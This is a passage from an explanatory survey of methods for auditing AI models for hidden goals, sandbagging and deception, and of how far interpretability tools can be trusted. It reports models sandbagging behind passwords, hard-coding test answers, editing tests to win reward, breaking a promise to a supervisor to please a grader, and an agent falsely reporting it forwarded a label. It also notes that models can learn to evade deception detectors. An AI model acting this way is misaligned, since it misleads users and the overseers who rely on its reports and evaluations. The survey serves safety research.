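| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only outputs. They worked because a second model generated many varied inputs for them. When the auditor had to write the inputs itself, these tools did no better than chat alone, partly because the auditor underused them. It never tried text continuation in two thirds of the attempts where that tool was available.

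Internal tools helped only on the easier models, which were trained with documents and the weaker method against confessing. On these, five internal tools raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered its success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points compared with chat alone. Sparse autoencoders had little effect on average, though they helped with some models. One of these expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of government. With two of the tools that read only outputs, the auditor discovered it in 15.

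The auditor was probably responsible for some of the shortfall. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder surfaced a closely related feature, for the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty often made them confess to misconduct they hadn't engaged in, and the auditor wasted effort on these false leads. A more capable auditor might get more out of the same tools.

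The best result also depends on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Raw text continuation succeeded over 80% of the time on models trained with documents, probably because these models can be prompted to write similar ones. On models trained with example conversations and the stronger method, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

An auditor who correctly guesses "flattery" has found a result the model regularly produces, but not necessarily a stored goal. The benchmark also can't show how often the auditor would report a hidden behavior in a model that has none, because every model in it had one and the auditor had to make ten guesses each time. Without that false positive rate, nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio of a successful guess.

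### Models that hide what they can do

In a game about detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, the UK AI Security Institute and its partners included models that did not sandbag. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, two of which did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password or had a particular format. The red team, which made the models, also gave some of them odd but harmless behaviours to mislead the auditors.

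The auditors, called the blue team, had the models' weights, all the test transcripts and, for comparison, a small model they knew was not sandbagging. In the first phase, which took 160 person-hours, they could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception. In the second phase, which took 80 person-hours, they could also train the models. The table gives their final probability that each model was sandbagging.

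| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks by imitating a smaller model | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent, but switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

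The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. The rules rewarded extreme probabilities, so the team probably exaggerated its confidence, but it also ranked the models poorly. In the first phase it flagged one of the two sandbaggers and all three innocent models. At face value, those rates give a likelihood ratio of 0.5, so a flag made a model *less* likely to be a sandbagger. Five models are too few to estimate this ratio well, but the result shows that a skilled team can get most of its classifications wrong.

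Cedar and Yew are real examples of the two cases Mahran's theory warns about. Cedar had learned to reproduce a weaker model's mistakes. The auditors found nothing suspicious in its transcripts and wrote that it was the only model they were confident should be deployed. Yew was the weak comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. The auditors expected it to be more capable, so its genuine failures looked deliberate to them.

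Probes were arguably the best method in the first phase. They indicated deception in Cedar on many tasks, but double negatives also triggered them, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on the readings. In an easier trial game, transcripts had been enough to catch one of two sandbaggers, with no false accusations.

Training worked better than reading transcripts or probing. Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned a model on one correct answer to a test question and measured how much it improved on the whole test. This fully restored Cedar's hidden abilities. It would also have exposed Oak, but the blue team ran out of time to try it on hacking challenges. A model that isn't sandbagging can improve too, as Baobab did by 10 percentage points on difficult science questions, so a large improvement doesn't prove sandbagging. A tester who only needs to know what the model can do may not have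 to settle whether it was sandbagging, and can measure its ability after the training.

The difficulty of these audits seems to come from concealment. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two innocent ones. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. A researcher working with an automated auditing agent classified all five correctly within two hours, from behaviour alone. The agent by itself exposed only one saboteur. It had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but this evidence disappeared when it averaged its scores over about 2,100 transcripts. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

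### Setting the grader against the users

Instead of searching for an unknown goal, Højmark and colleagues test a particular suspicion, which is that a model follows what its grader rewards rather than what users or developers want. Behaviour usually can't distinguish the two, because a good grader rewards what the developers intended. The researchers therefore change what the model believes about them:

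1. Write thousands of documents describing a world in which the grader favours one behaviour and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, favours the opposite.
2. Train a copy of the model on these documents.
3. Train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare them:

gap = (rate of the behaviour when the grader favours it) − (rate when the grader opposes it).

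A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. The opposing authority is necessary because a model that learns only what the grader likes might assume that users like it too. The researchers use training instead of a line in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the line or recognise it as a test.

They applied the method to versions of o3 saved during training that rewarded it for solving tasks, before any safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to complete its task. A late version broke the promise in 87% of runs when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and the leadership wanted honesty. It broke the promise in 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted tasks finished. For an early version, the figures were 40% and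 24%. The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late version and about 2 in the early one.

The growth was mainly in how much weight the model gave the grader. When the researchers set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the leadership, the gap changed comparatively little over training. This makes it less likely that the late version had simply learned more from the documents.

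Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on planted goals. They trained three copies of an open-weight OpenAI model, one each to please the grader, users and the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly ranked the grader slightly ahead of users for the model trained to please users. They then tested two models that had learned to edit tests when Redwood Research, a nonprofit, trained them by rewarding code that passed. In a choice between two coding styles, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than test editing.

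This method gives causal evidence about which authority the model follows. It requires permission to train the model but doesn't require interpreting its activations. It can't find a goal that nobody suspects. For example, a reviewer that secretly favours one flawed program might show no preference between its grader and its users. The method also can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid being changed, although the two could behave very differently once oversight ends. Because the researchers had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked, a gap of zero on a new model could mean that the documents failed.

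### From planted goals to goals that arise in training

A method that finds planted goals may do better or worse on goals that arise on their own. Training a model briefly for one behaviour tends to change a small, readable part of its representations, so Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their models are easier to audit than ones whose behaviour emerged more diffusely. The sandbagging game, in contrast, may be harder than a real case. The red team directly trained its models to underperform, so they had no need to reason about it in writing, whereas a model that decided to underperform might leave that reasoning in its chain of thought. But Taylor and colleagues also note that training may restore hidden abilities more easily in password-locked models than in real sandbaggers. An auditor therefore can't apply a success rate from these games to a new model, or even assume that the rate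 is too high or too low.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* provides a more direct comparison. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted, such as a model's coding error caused by misleading parameter names. They edited the prompt, for instance by renaming the parameters, and measured whether the behaviour changed. Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted the results of such edits. In some trials it saw only the transcript, and in others it could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder or a similar tool that describes activations in words.

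None of the tools improved its predictions, although the researchers had chosen each one because it had helped in earlier games with fine-tuned models. The tools' output usually included the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, which were usually visible in the transcript anyway, but it almost never stated that one caused the other.

Most of these behaviours were simple mistakes or odd choices, so the result doesn't show that the tools would fail to reveal a hidden goal. A model may represent a plan to fool a grader more clearly than it represents a coding error. But Karvonen and colleagues don't find it encouraging that the tools gave no benefit where researchers could check the answers. They recommend treating a causal claim based on such tools as suggestive until someone tests it by changing the prompt or the activations. For example, if a tool's output suggests that a model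 bypassed a restriction because it thought it had permission, researchers should remove the apparent permission and see whether the model still bypasses the restriction.

The o3 results are better evidence about natural goals in one respect, because nobody set out to make the model favour its grader. But there is also no known right answer for o3, so researchers can only check whether different methods agree, which they do so far. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that the model also wrote more about graders and oversight as the same training run went on. However, both also worked on the study by Højmark and colleagues, and the two studies cover the same single training run.

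## Finding out whether an interpretability method can be trusted

Karvonen and colleagues tested tools that had all helped auditors with planted behaviours, but none helped with ordinary ones. One success is therefore weak evidence for a method. Suppose a developer reports that a probe can show when the code reviewer has detected a security hole. A sceptical reader could ask for six checks, listed roughly from least to most effort.

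| Check | What failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Run the same method on a network with random weights | The random network gives an equally good result |
| Compare with a simple baseline | A plainer method, such as counting words, does as well |
| Test on a new kind of material | Accuracy falls towards guessing |
| Change the proposed mechanism | Behaviour stays the same, or a random change has the same effect |
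| Repeat the analysis with a new random start | The main findings differ |
| Try cases with planted answers | The method misses the answer, or finds one in a clean model |

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity predicted the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise produce about 50 false positives.

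*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, since revised) argues that AI research has a similar problem. In one demonstration, the researchers replaced all the weights of BERT, an older language model, with random numbers and then gave it film reviews. Some of the activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. A random network has learned nothing about films, but it turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn that the numbers produced by "awful" usually come from bad reviews.

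The proposed remedy is to apply the method to the real network and to B random versions of it, then calculate

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 20 random versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The researchers used 100. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random versions. The test used only 1,000 sentences, so it could have missed a small difference. When the probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, those on the middle layers did do better than probes on the random versions.

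A probe that fails this check may still be useful for sorting reviews. But its accuracy is no evidence that the model computed the sentiment, and a program that reads the words directly might do just as well.

Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision, can be misleading. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a 2018 study in which many of these maps hardly changed when researchers randomised the network. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that doesn't use the network at all. They looked convincing because people find edges informative.

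The scores researchers use to grade interpretability methods need the same check. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained sparse autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. One existing score barely differed among the three on either of two image collections.

### Four kinds of error

*The Dead Salmons* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can go wrong:

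- Estimation error comes from too little data or careless statistics. The salmon's uncorrected tests are an example.
- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. If a model stored the days of the week as points around a circle, for instance, no single direction would describe them well.
- Non-identifiability means that incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. The neuron in Lee and colleagues' translation example, which could represent either "doctor" or "male", has this problem.
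- A mismatch between measurement and claim occurs when researchers measure one thing and report another. A probe can read the location of a city from a model's later layers, which might suggest that the model computes a map. But much of that information is already present in the numbers that represent the city's name before the first layer, and about as much survives a pass through random layers.

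Ordinary statistical care deals with the first error, and comparison with random networks exposes much of the last. In the city example, the trained model's final layers beat the random ones, so the model adds some spatial information of its own. But this comparison can't show which of several well-fitting explanations is right.

### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

The natural baseline for a sparse autoencoder is a probe on the raw activations. If each of the autoencoder's features stands for one concept, a probe built from a few features should not pick up accidental patterns in the training data, so researchers had reason to expect it to work better on new data.

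Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes built on sparse autoencoders on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they chose the most promising method on one set of data and scored it on another. They did this with and without autoencoder probes among the options. Including the autoencoder probes slightly lowered the average score when data was plentiful, and brought no meaningful gain when examples were scarce or one answer was much more common than the other. In a direct comparison, the autoencoder probes were also no better at handling wrong labels. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall that promising results for autoencoders kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

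Sparse autoencoder features should have helped most on new material. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise harmful requests disguised by some jailbreaks, then tested them on other jailbreaks. Plain probes were nearly perfect on both the familiar and the new jailbreaks. Probes built from about 20 autoencoder features did well on the familiar ones but clearly worse on the new ones. A plain probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, so the reconstruction had apparently lost relevant information. The team decided to deprioritise fundamental research on sparse autoencoders.

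Later results have mostly been similar. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built from known features, so the right answers are known. Plain probes had an average F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, with 1 being perfect) of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) changed how autoencoders are trained and substantially improved their results on new domains, but probes on raw activations still did better.

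Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They froze parts of it at random values, or let its feature directions move only a limited distance from a random start, and trained the rest. These versions scored almost as well as fully trained ones on how interpretable their features looked (0.87 against 0.90) and on probing (0.69 against 0.72), and about the same on targeted edits to the model (0.73 against 0.72). They weren't entirely random, since where directions could move, up to 36% of each one's squared length could be learned. The result counts more against the scores than against autoencoders, because it shows that a good score doesn't require well-learned features.

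Plain probes can also fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. A probe might be trained on examples that pair concept 1 with concept 2, and 2 with 3, and then be tested on 1 with 3. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that both plain probes and sparse autoencoders failed such tests when the activations had to represent more concepts than they had dimensions.

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for has no labelled examples for training a plain probe, but an autoencoder's list of features may suggest something to investigate. Using an autoencoder, the Google DeepMind team found that harmful and harmless requests in their data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They removed these differences before comparing the methods, which may have helped the plain probes too. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also reveal flaws of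 this kind. A plain probe seems the better default for monitoring a known behaviour, and the main argument for autoencoders is their use in exploration.

### Interventions and rival explanations

If an explanation correctly identifies the mechanism behind a behaviour, changing that mechanism should change the behaviour in the predicted way. An accurate probe can still fail this test. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that success at detecting deception did not coincide with success at controlling it.

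But interventions can mislead as well, because networks often have more than one way of producing the same output. *The Dead Salmons* gives a tiny example. A network receives a 0 or a 1. Components A and B each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Three explanations reproduce every output:

1. A does the work.
2. B does the work.
3. Both contribute.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, since A alone and B alone are equally simple. Switching off either A or B changes nothing, which might suggest that the one switched off is irrelevant. A better experiment is to force A to 1 while the input is 0. The output becomes 1, although it would stay at 0 if it depended only on B. Forcing B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way, so only the third explanation remains.

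This experiment was easy to design because the researchers knew the network had two pathways. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the rival explanations, and backup pathways may operate only in some contexts. *The Dead Salmons* cites exhaustive studies of toy networks that found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, including in random networks. It recommends that researchers report every explanation that still fits instead of picking one.

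Researchers who believe that a network runs one particular algorithm face the same difficulty, because they need evidence that singles that algorithm out. The difficulty also has practical consequences. Suppose the code reviewer has two mechanisms, either of which is enough to make it approve a certain flawed program. An auditor finds one and shows that it is sufficient for the approval. The explanation is correct but incomplete, and disabling that mechanism won't stop the code reviewer from approving the program.

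### Repeat runs and planted answers

Sparse autoencoders start training from random numbers, so a reviewer can check whether a second run finds the same features. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in several models the features that mattered most to the model recurred less reliably than others. They ranked features by how much worse the model's predictions became when they removed each one. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in a separate run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

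They traced the problem to a few enormous activations, which put most of the variation along a single direction. An autoencoder can build that direction from many different sets of features, and the set differs from run to run. The direction also inflates the usual measure of quality. If it holds 99.9% of the variation, an autoencoder that perfectly reproduces only that direction scores 99.9%. For Qwen-2.5-7B, an open-weight model, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of all variation but left 33% of the variation outside that direction unexplained.

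Delisle and Tan's correction removes the direction before training and adds it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, which suggests that some failures of this check are fixable. But even after the correction, only 44–68% of all features recurred. An auditor who attributes a behaviour to one feature should therefore confirm that a second run also finds that feature.

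A method can give the same answer every time and still be wrong, so the last check tests it on data where the right answer is known. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variation, but the best recovered only 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. This is a problem for safety work, where the feature of interest may rarely be active. Real activations may be structured differently, so the percentages probably don't apply to them, but the experiment shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features.

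### One lie in 100,000 responses

A method can pass many of these checks and still produce mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested the probes in scenarios where a model deceived without being told to, such as by hiding insider trading. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary chats, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

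Suppose a service produces 10 million responses, of which 100 are deceptive. Taking the lower figure, the probe catches

100 × 0.95 = 95 deceptive responses,

and raises false alarms on

9,999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 100,000 honest ones.

Only about one alarm in 1,050 is real. An alarm is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 95, but the prior odds are only about 1 to 100,000. At one minute per alarm, reviewers would need almost 1,700 hours to read them all.

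The total number of alarms wouldn't reveal the deception either, because the number of false alarms would vary by chance by about 300 from one batch of 10 million responses to the next, which is more than the 95 real alarms. The same probe would be far more useful in a targeted audit where 1% of responses were deceptive, because about half of its alarms would be real.

A second check with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged responses, would miss about five of the 95 deceptive ones but cut the false alarms to 1,000. One in 12 of the remaining alarms would be real, and reviewers could read them all in about 18 hours.

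This calculation assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently. If both tend to flag fiction, a short story that triggers a false alarm in the first will probably trigger one in the second. If the second check repeated half of the first one's false alarms, 50,000 would remain. Two probes trained on similar data are therefore a poor pair. Comparing an agent's report with the record of its actions would probably be a better second check, because it uses different evidence.

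Combining probes to catch more kinds of deception also increases false alarms. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes for 16 types of deception, and the matching probe beat a general one on artificial examples of 12 of those types. But if a monitor raised an alarm whenever any of 16 independent probes did, and each probe had a 1% false-positive rate, it would flag about 15% of honest responses.

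The 1% figure is uncertain. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' performance only by following the code where it appeared to differ from the original paper. The paper describes averaging the scores within each response and setting the threshold so that 1% of responses exceed it, but the code set the threshold at the top 1% of individual tokens. Average scores vary less than single-token scores, so the actual rate on similar chats may have been below 1%. Either way, a developer would have to measure the rate again on the service's own traffic.

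### What deception probes respond to

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, asked whether such probes follow the truth or something that usually accompanies it. They had models answer factual questions as an ordinary assistant and in roles such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first, every true answer came with the assistant's prompt and every false one with a role-play prompt, so a probe could succeed by reading the prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the role-play prompt.

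In another test, the true answer broke an instruction and the false answer followed it. The model was told to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and its two possible answers were "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate the false answer as more truthful.

| Probe | Different prompts | Same role-play prompt | True answer breaks an instruction |
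|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, trained on role-play | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Cooney and colleagues, asks "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The older probes seem to have learned partly whether the model was following instructions. The new probe's training data included false answers that obeyed an instruction, so its perfect score in the last column is expected. Its result on role-play is better evidence, since it never trained on those roles. But there may be other accidental cues that nobody has tested for. On Gemma 4, a newer Google model, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of the researchers' tests for such cues, yet scored only 0.17 on role-play.

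Training a model against a detector can also make the detector unreliable, because the model may learn to evade it instead of becoming honest.

### Deciding which answers are deceptive

When a model plays a flat-earther, von Klinski and colleagues count its answer as a lie because it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. But a user who asked for a flat-earther isn't deceived, so someone looking for deception might not want the probe to flag the answer. Whether the probe has failed therefore depends on how the answer is labeled.

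Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, consider this the main obstacle in the field. To measure how often a detector is right, researchers need responses that they know are deceptive, and they mostly get these by placing models in invented scenarios. In one, the model plays a secret service agent whom the US president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own rigid posture and unwavering gaze, so it was probably writing fiction rather than trying to deceive anyone.

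A prompt may also change what a model treats as true. The same researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini stuck to this so firmly that they thought the prompt had changed its belief about its identity, which would make its false answer an honest mistake.

Researchers sometimes take their labels from the instructions, counting every response to "be deceptive" as a lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calculates how often this is right. If a model lies at rate h when told to be honest and at rate d when told to deceive, and both instructions are equally common, the labels are correct at a rate of

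½ × [(1 − h) + d].

With h at 5% and d at 75%, for example, 15% of the labels are wrong. If the model always obeys, every label is correct, but a probe that detects the instruction fits the data as well as one that detects lies. Such probes did not consistently rank lies above honest answers when tested on a model's own responses in a game.

The chain of thought can provide better labels. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes on models with planted hidden goals and, for one comparison, kept only lies where the written reasoning revealed the goal. The median AUROC was 0.93 on questions released with the models and 0.95 on the researchers' own questions. These labels are fairly reliable, but a probe that does well on them may still miss lies whose motive the model never writes down.

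Labels can also come from a record of what an agent did. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave agents everyday office and shopping tasks in which something went wrong. One task was to forward a return shipping label that turned out to be unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem. Another wrote its own text file, sent it under the original filename and reported that it had forwarded the printable label. This second agent got the higher score for completing the task. An AI judge compared each agent's report with the record and counted false claims as deceptive, but not failures that the agent admitted.

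This separates honest failure from a misleading report without requiring a theory of what the model intended. That may be enough for a user who relies on the report. But Zhang and colleagues don't claim to measure intent, so a probe trained on their labels might detect careless claims of success as well as deliberate lies.

To tell a habit from a strategy, researchers can change what the deceived person believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda compare the problem to interpreting a dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining the same way when its owner is plainly sceptical, habit is more likely. Similarly, a model that lies for a purpose should change its story when the lie can no longer work. But each new prompt may also change what the model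 believes or whether it takes the scene seriously, so researchers must check for these changes before using the result as a label.

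## Whether internal evidence can show that something is absent

A safety case often has to show that something is absent, for instance that an AI code reviewer has no mechanism for approving one particular flawed program. Tests can't establish this, because nobody can try every program. But a network has finitely many weights, and its developer has all of them. This suggests a different exhaustive check, in which auditors list everything the model represents and examine the list instead of testing every input.

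### Checking a list of features

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic proposed showing that a feature is absent from a network by listing every feature the network has, an idea that became known as enumerative safety. It came out of their work on superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Most features are rarely active, so overlapping ones seldom interfere with each other, but the overlap makes it hard to find features by looking at one unit at a time. The researchers hoped that a method for separating the features would produce a complete list.

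*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) explains why such a list would be useful. Developers would like to say that a model will never manipulate people, but machine learning normally deals with averages over some population of inputs, while "never" covers every input, including kinds that nobody has seen. If all of a model's behaviour is built from its features, a statement about every feature is in some sense a statement about all its behaviour. Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

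A large team or another model could read every feature on the list, whereas no team could try all 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts. Anthropic has trained a sparse autoencoder with 34 million features. At one minute per feature, one person would need about 280 working years to read them all.

Auditors can't just search the list for deception, though, because a model that understands crime novels has to represent deception too. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports features for deception, power-seeking and unsafe code in Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, and steering with them changed its outputs in the expected ways. The paper warns that the mere existence of these features shouldn't change anyone's view of how dangerous the model is. The important questions are when they become active and which circuits they belong to. For the code reviewer, a useful claim would be that the feature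 for security holes never contributes to a Yes. To support that claim, an auditor needs to know how the features are connected as well as what they represent.

### What the list leaves out

Anthropic's researchers have speculated that there may be "orders of magnitude" more features than the 34 million they found. One reason is that models can recite facts for which nobody has found a feature. Korznikov and colleagues found, using artificial data, that rare features are the easiest to miss. A mechanism for approving one flawed program might be active only once in billions of tokens.

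A longer list of features may not solve this. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a researcher on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. The model has six features, but a large enough autoencoder might learn nine, one for each coloured shape. In the extreme case, the autoencoder would learn a separate feature for every example in its data. Checking the list would then be the same as checking the examples, which the auditor wanted to avoid.

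The features also don't account for everything in the activations. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, found that pushing an autoencoder to use fewer features at a time made its reconstructions less accurate. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measured the loss in a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. It used a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but covers many layers with one list of features. Replacing parts of the model with the crosscoder's reconstruction preserved more than 90% of the first layer's contribution to the model's predictions, but only 13% of the last layer's. A harmful mechanism could be in the missing part, and someone reading the list of features would see no sign of it.

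Auditors would also have to rely on descriptions of the features. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe each feature after seeing text that activated it, then predict from the description how active the feature would be on other text. For the first five features in one layer, the correlation between predicted and actual activity ranged from −0.11, for the description "actions performed by a subject or object", to 0.57. Newer models may write better descriptions, but an auditor would still need to know how often those descriptions are wrong.

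A correct description of a feature can still mislead. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that was active only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Other features responded to the apostrophes in words like "I'll" and "don't". An auditor could similarly assume that a feature covers security holes in general when it covers only those in one programming language. Finding that this feature never contributes to a Yes would provide no evidence about the other languages.

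The DeepMind researcher's essay raises the more basic objection that a feature's meaning depends on how the network uses it. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. An auditor who looked only at which texts activated such a feature might never work out what it was for. A network's behavior may also reflect knowledge that no feature represents. For example, a network could make legal knight moves in chess through separate habits, with no representation of the rule. If a harmful tendency worked this way, even a complete list of features wouldn't contain it.

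### Harmless features in harmful combinations

Suppose that a unit in the code reviewer computes

output = max(0, a + b − 1.5),

where a is 1 if the program handles logins and b is 1 if a particular contributor wrote it. Either feature alone leaves the output at zero. Together they raise it to 0.5, and if this unit pushes the reviewer towards Yes, the contributor can get flawed login code approved. Both features look innocent on the list.

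With 34 million features, there are about 580 trillion pairs. A computer that checked a million combinations per second would need 18 years for the pairs and about 200 million years for groups of three. Auditors could skip features that are never active together or never affect the same unit, but they would have to show that this holds for every possible input.

Interactions matter even in the small story-writing model. On average, the strongest feature at each unit supplied only 30% of the total input from all features. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each unit in the middle layer, they retained 10% of the performance that the full reconstruction had recovered. They raised this to 63% by training the crosscoder to concentrate each unit's input in one feature. But pushing this further made the full reconstruction worse, and the training changes only the description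 of the model, not the model itself. Their initial results also show significant interactions in "sleeper agents", models like those of Hubinger and colleagues that are trained to misbehave when a trigger appears.

Butler and Finelli considered whether engineers could replace impossibly long tests with reasoning about a system's internal structure. In one common design, three teams write separate versions of a program and the system uses the majority output, so it fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the chance of a system failure within an hour is about one in 100 million. If the failures aren't independent, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

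Testing can't confirm that the failures are independent. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, even though joint failures would be over 300 times more common than if the versions failed independently. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independent versions would have had.

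An auditor who checks features one by one similarly assumes that combinations of features do nothing new. Tests might reveal a dangerous combination that occurs often, but the list of features was supposed to cover the ones too rare for tests to find.

### Proofs that assume the worst

Researchers can avoid assumptions about the parts they don't understand by proving a result that holds however badly those parts behave. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 models, each with one layer and a single attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model started from a different random initialization, and on average the models were right 99.92% of the time.

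The attention head gives larger numbers more weight and copies the number it attends to most. Each increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4, so the head attends almost entirely to 40 when given 10, 20, 30 and 40.

There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so the researchers could prove a model's accuracy by running it on all of them. To shorten the proof, they used what they knew about the mechanism. For example, they proved that if a model is right on certain simplified versions of an input, each containing at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the original. Shorter proofs grouped more cases and used the worst case in each group.

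| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group cases using the attention mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without using the fact that some parts barely vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

The models are the same throughout the table, and every proof is valid. The proved accuracy falls because the shorter proofs rely on worst-case assumptions about more of the model. For proofs of the same kind, the bound tended to be tighter when the explanation fitted the model more closely, so a proof can also be used to assess an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how the method can turn any mechanistic explanation into a guaranteed bound, however the explanation was produced.

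Small unexplained errors are the main obstacle. Gross and colleagues tried replacing each of several matrices in the model with a simpler approximation. Each approximation was close, but the proof had to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed essentially nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up in a real network.

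*Interactions between crosscoder features* shows how researchers could, in principle, build such a proof automatically from a list of features. The limit on the error grows from layer to layer:

limit after a layer = K × (limit before it) + new error,

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input. Suppose K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01. After ten layers, the limit is about 10, or a thousand times the error that one layer adds. The researchers obtained meaningful bounds within single layers of one type, but not for a whole model. One purpose of their interaction measure is to show how much of the error comes from features acting together.

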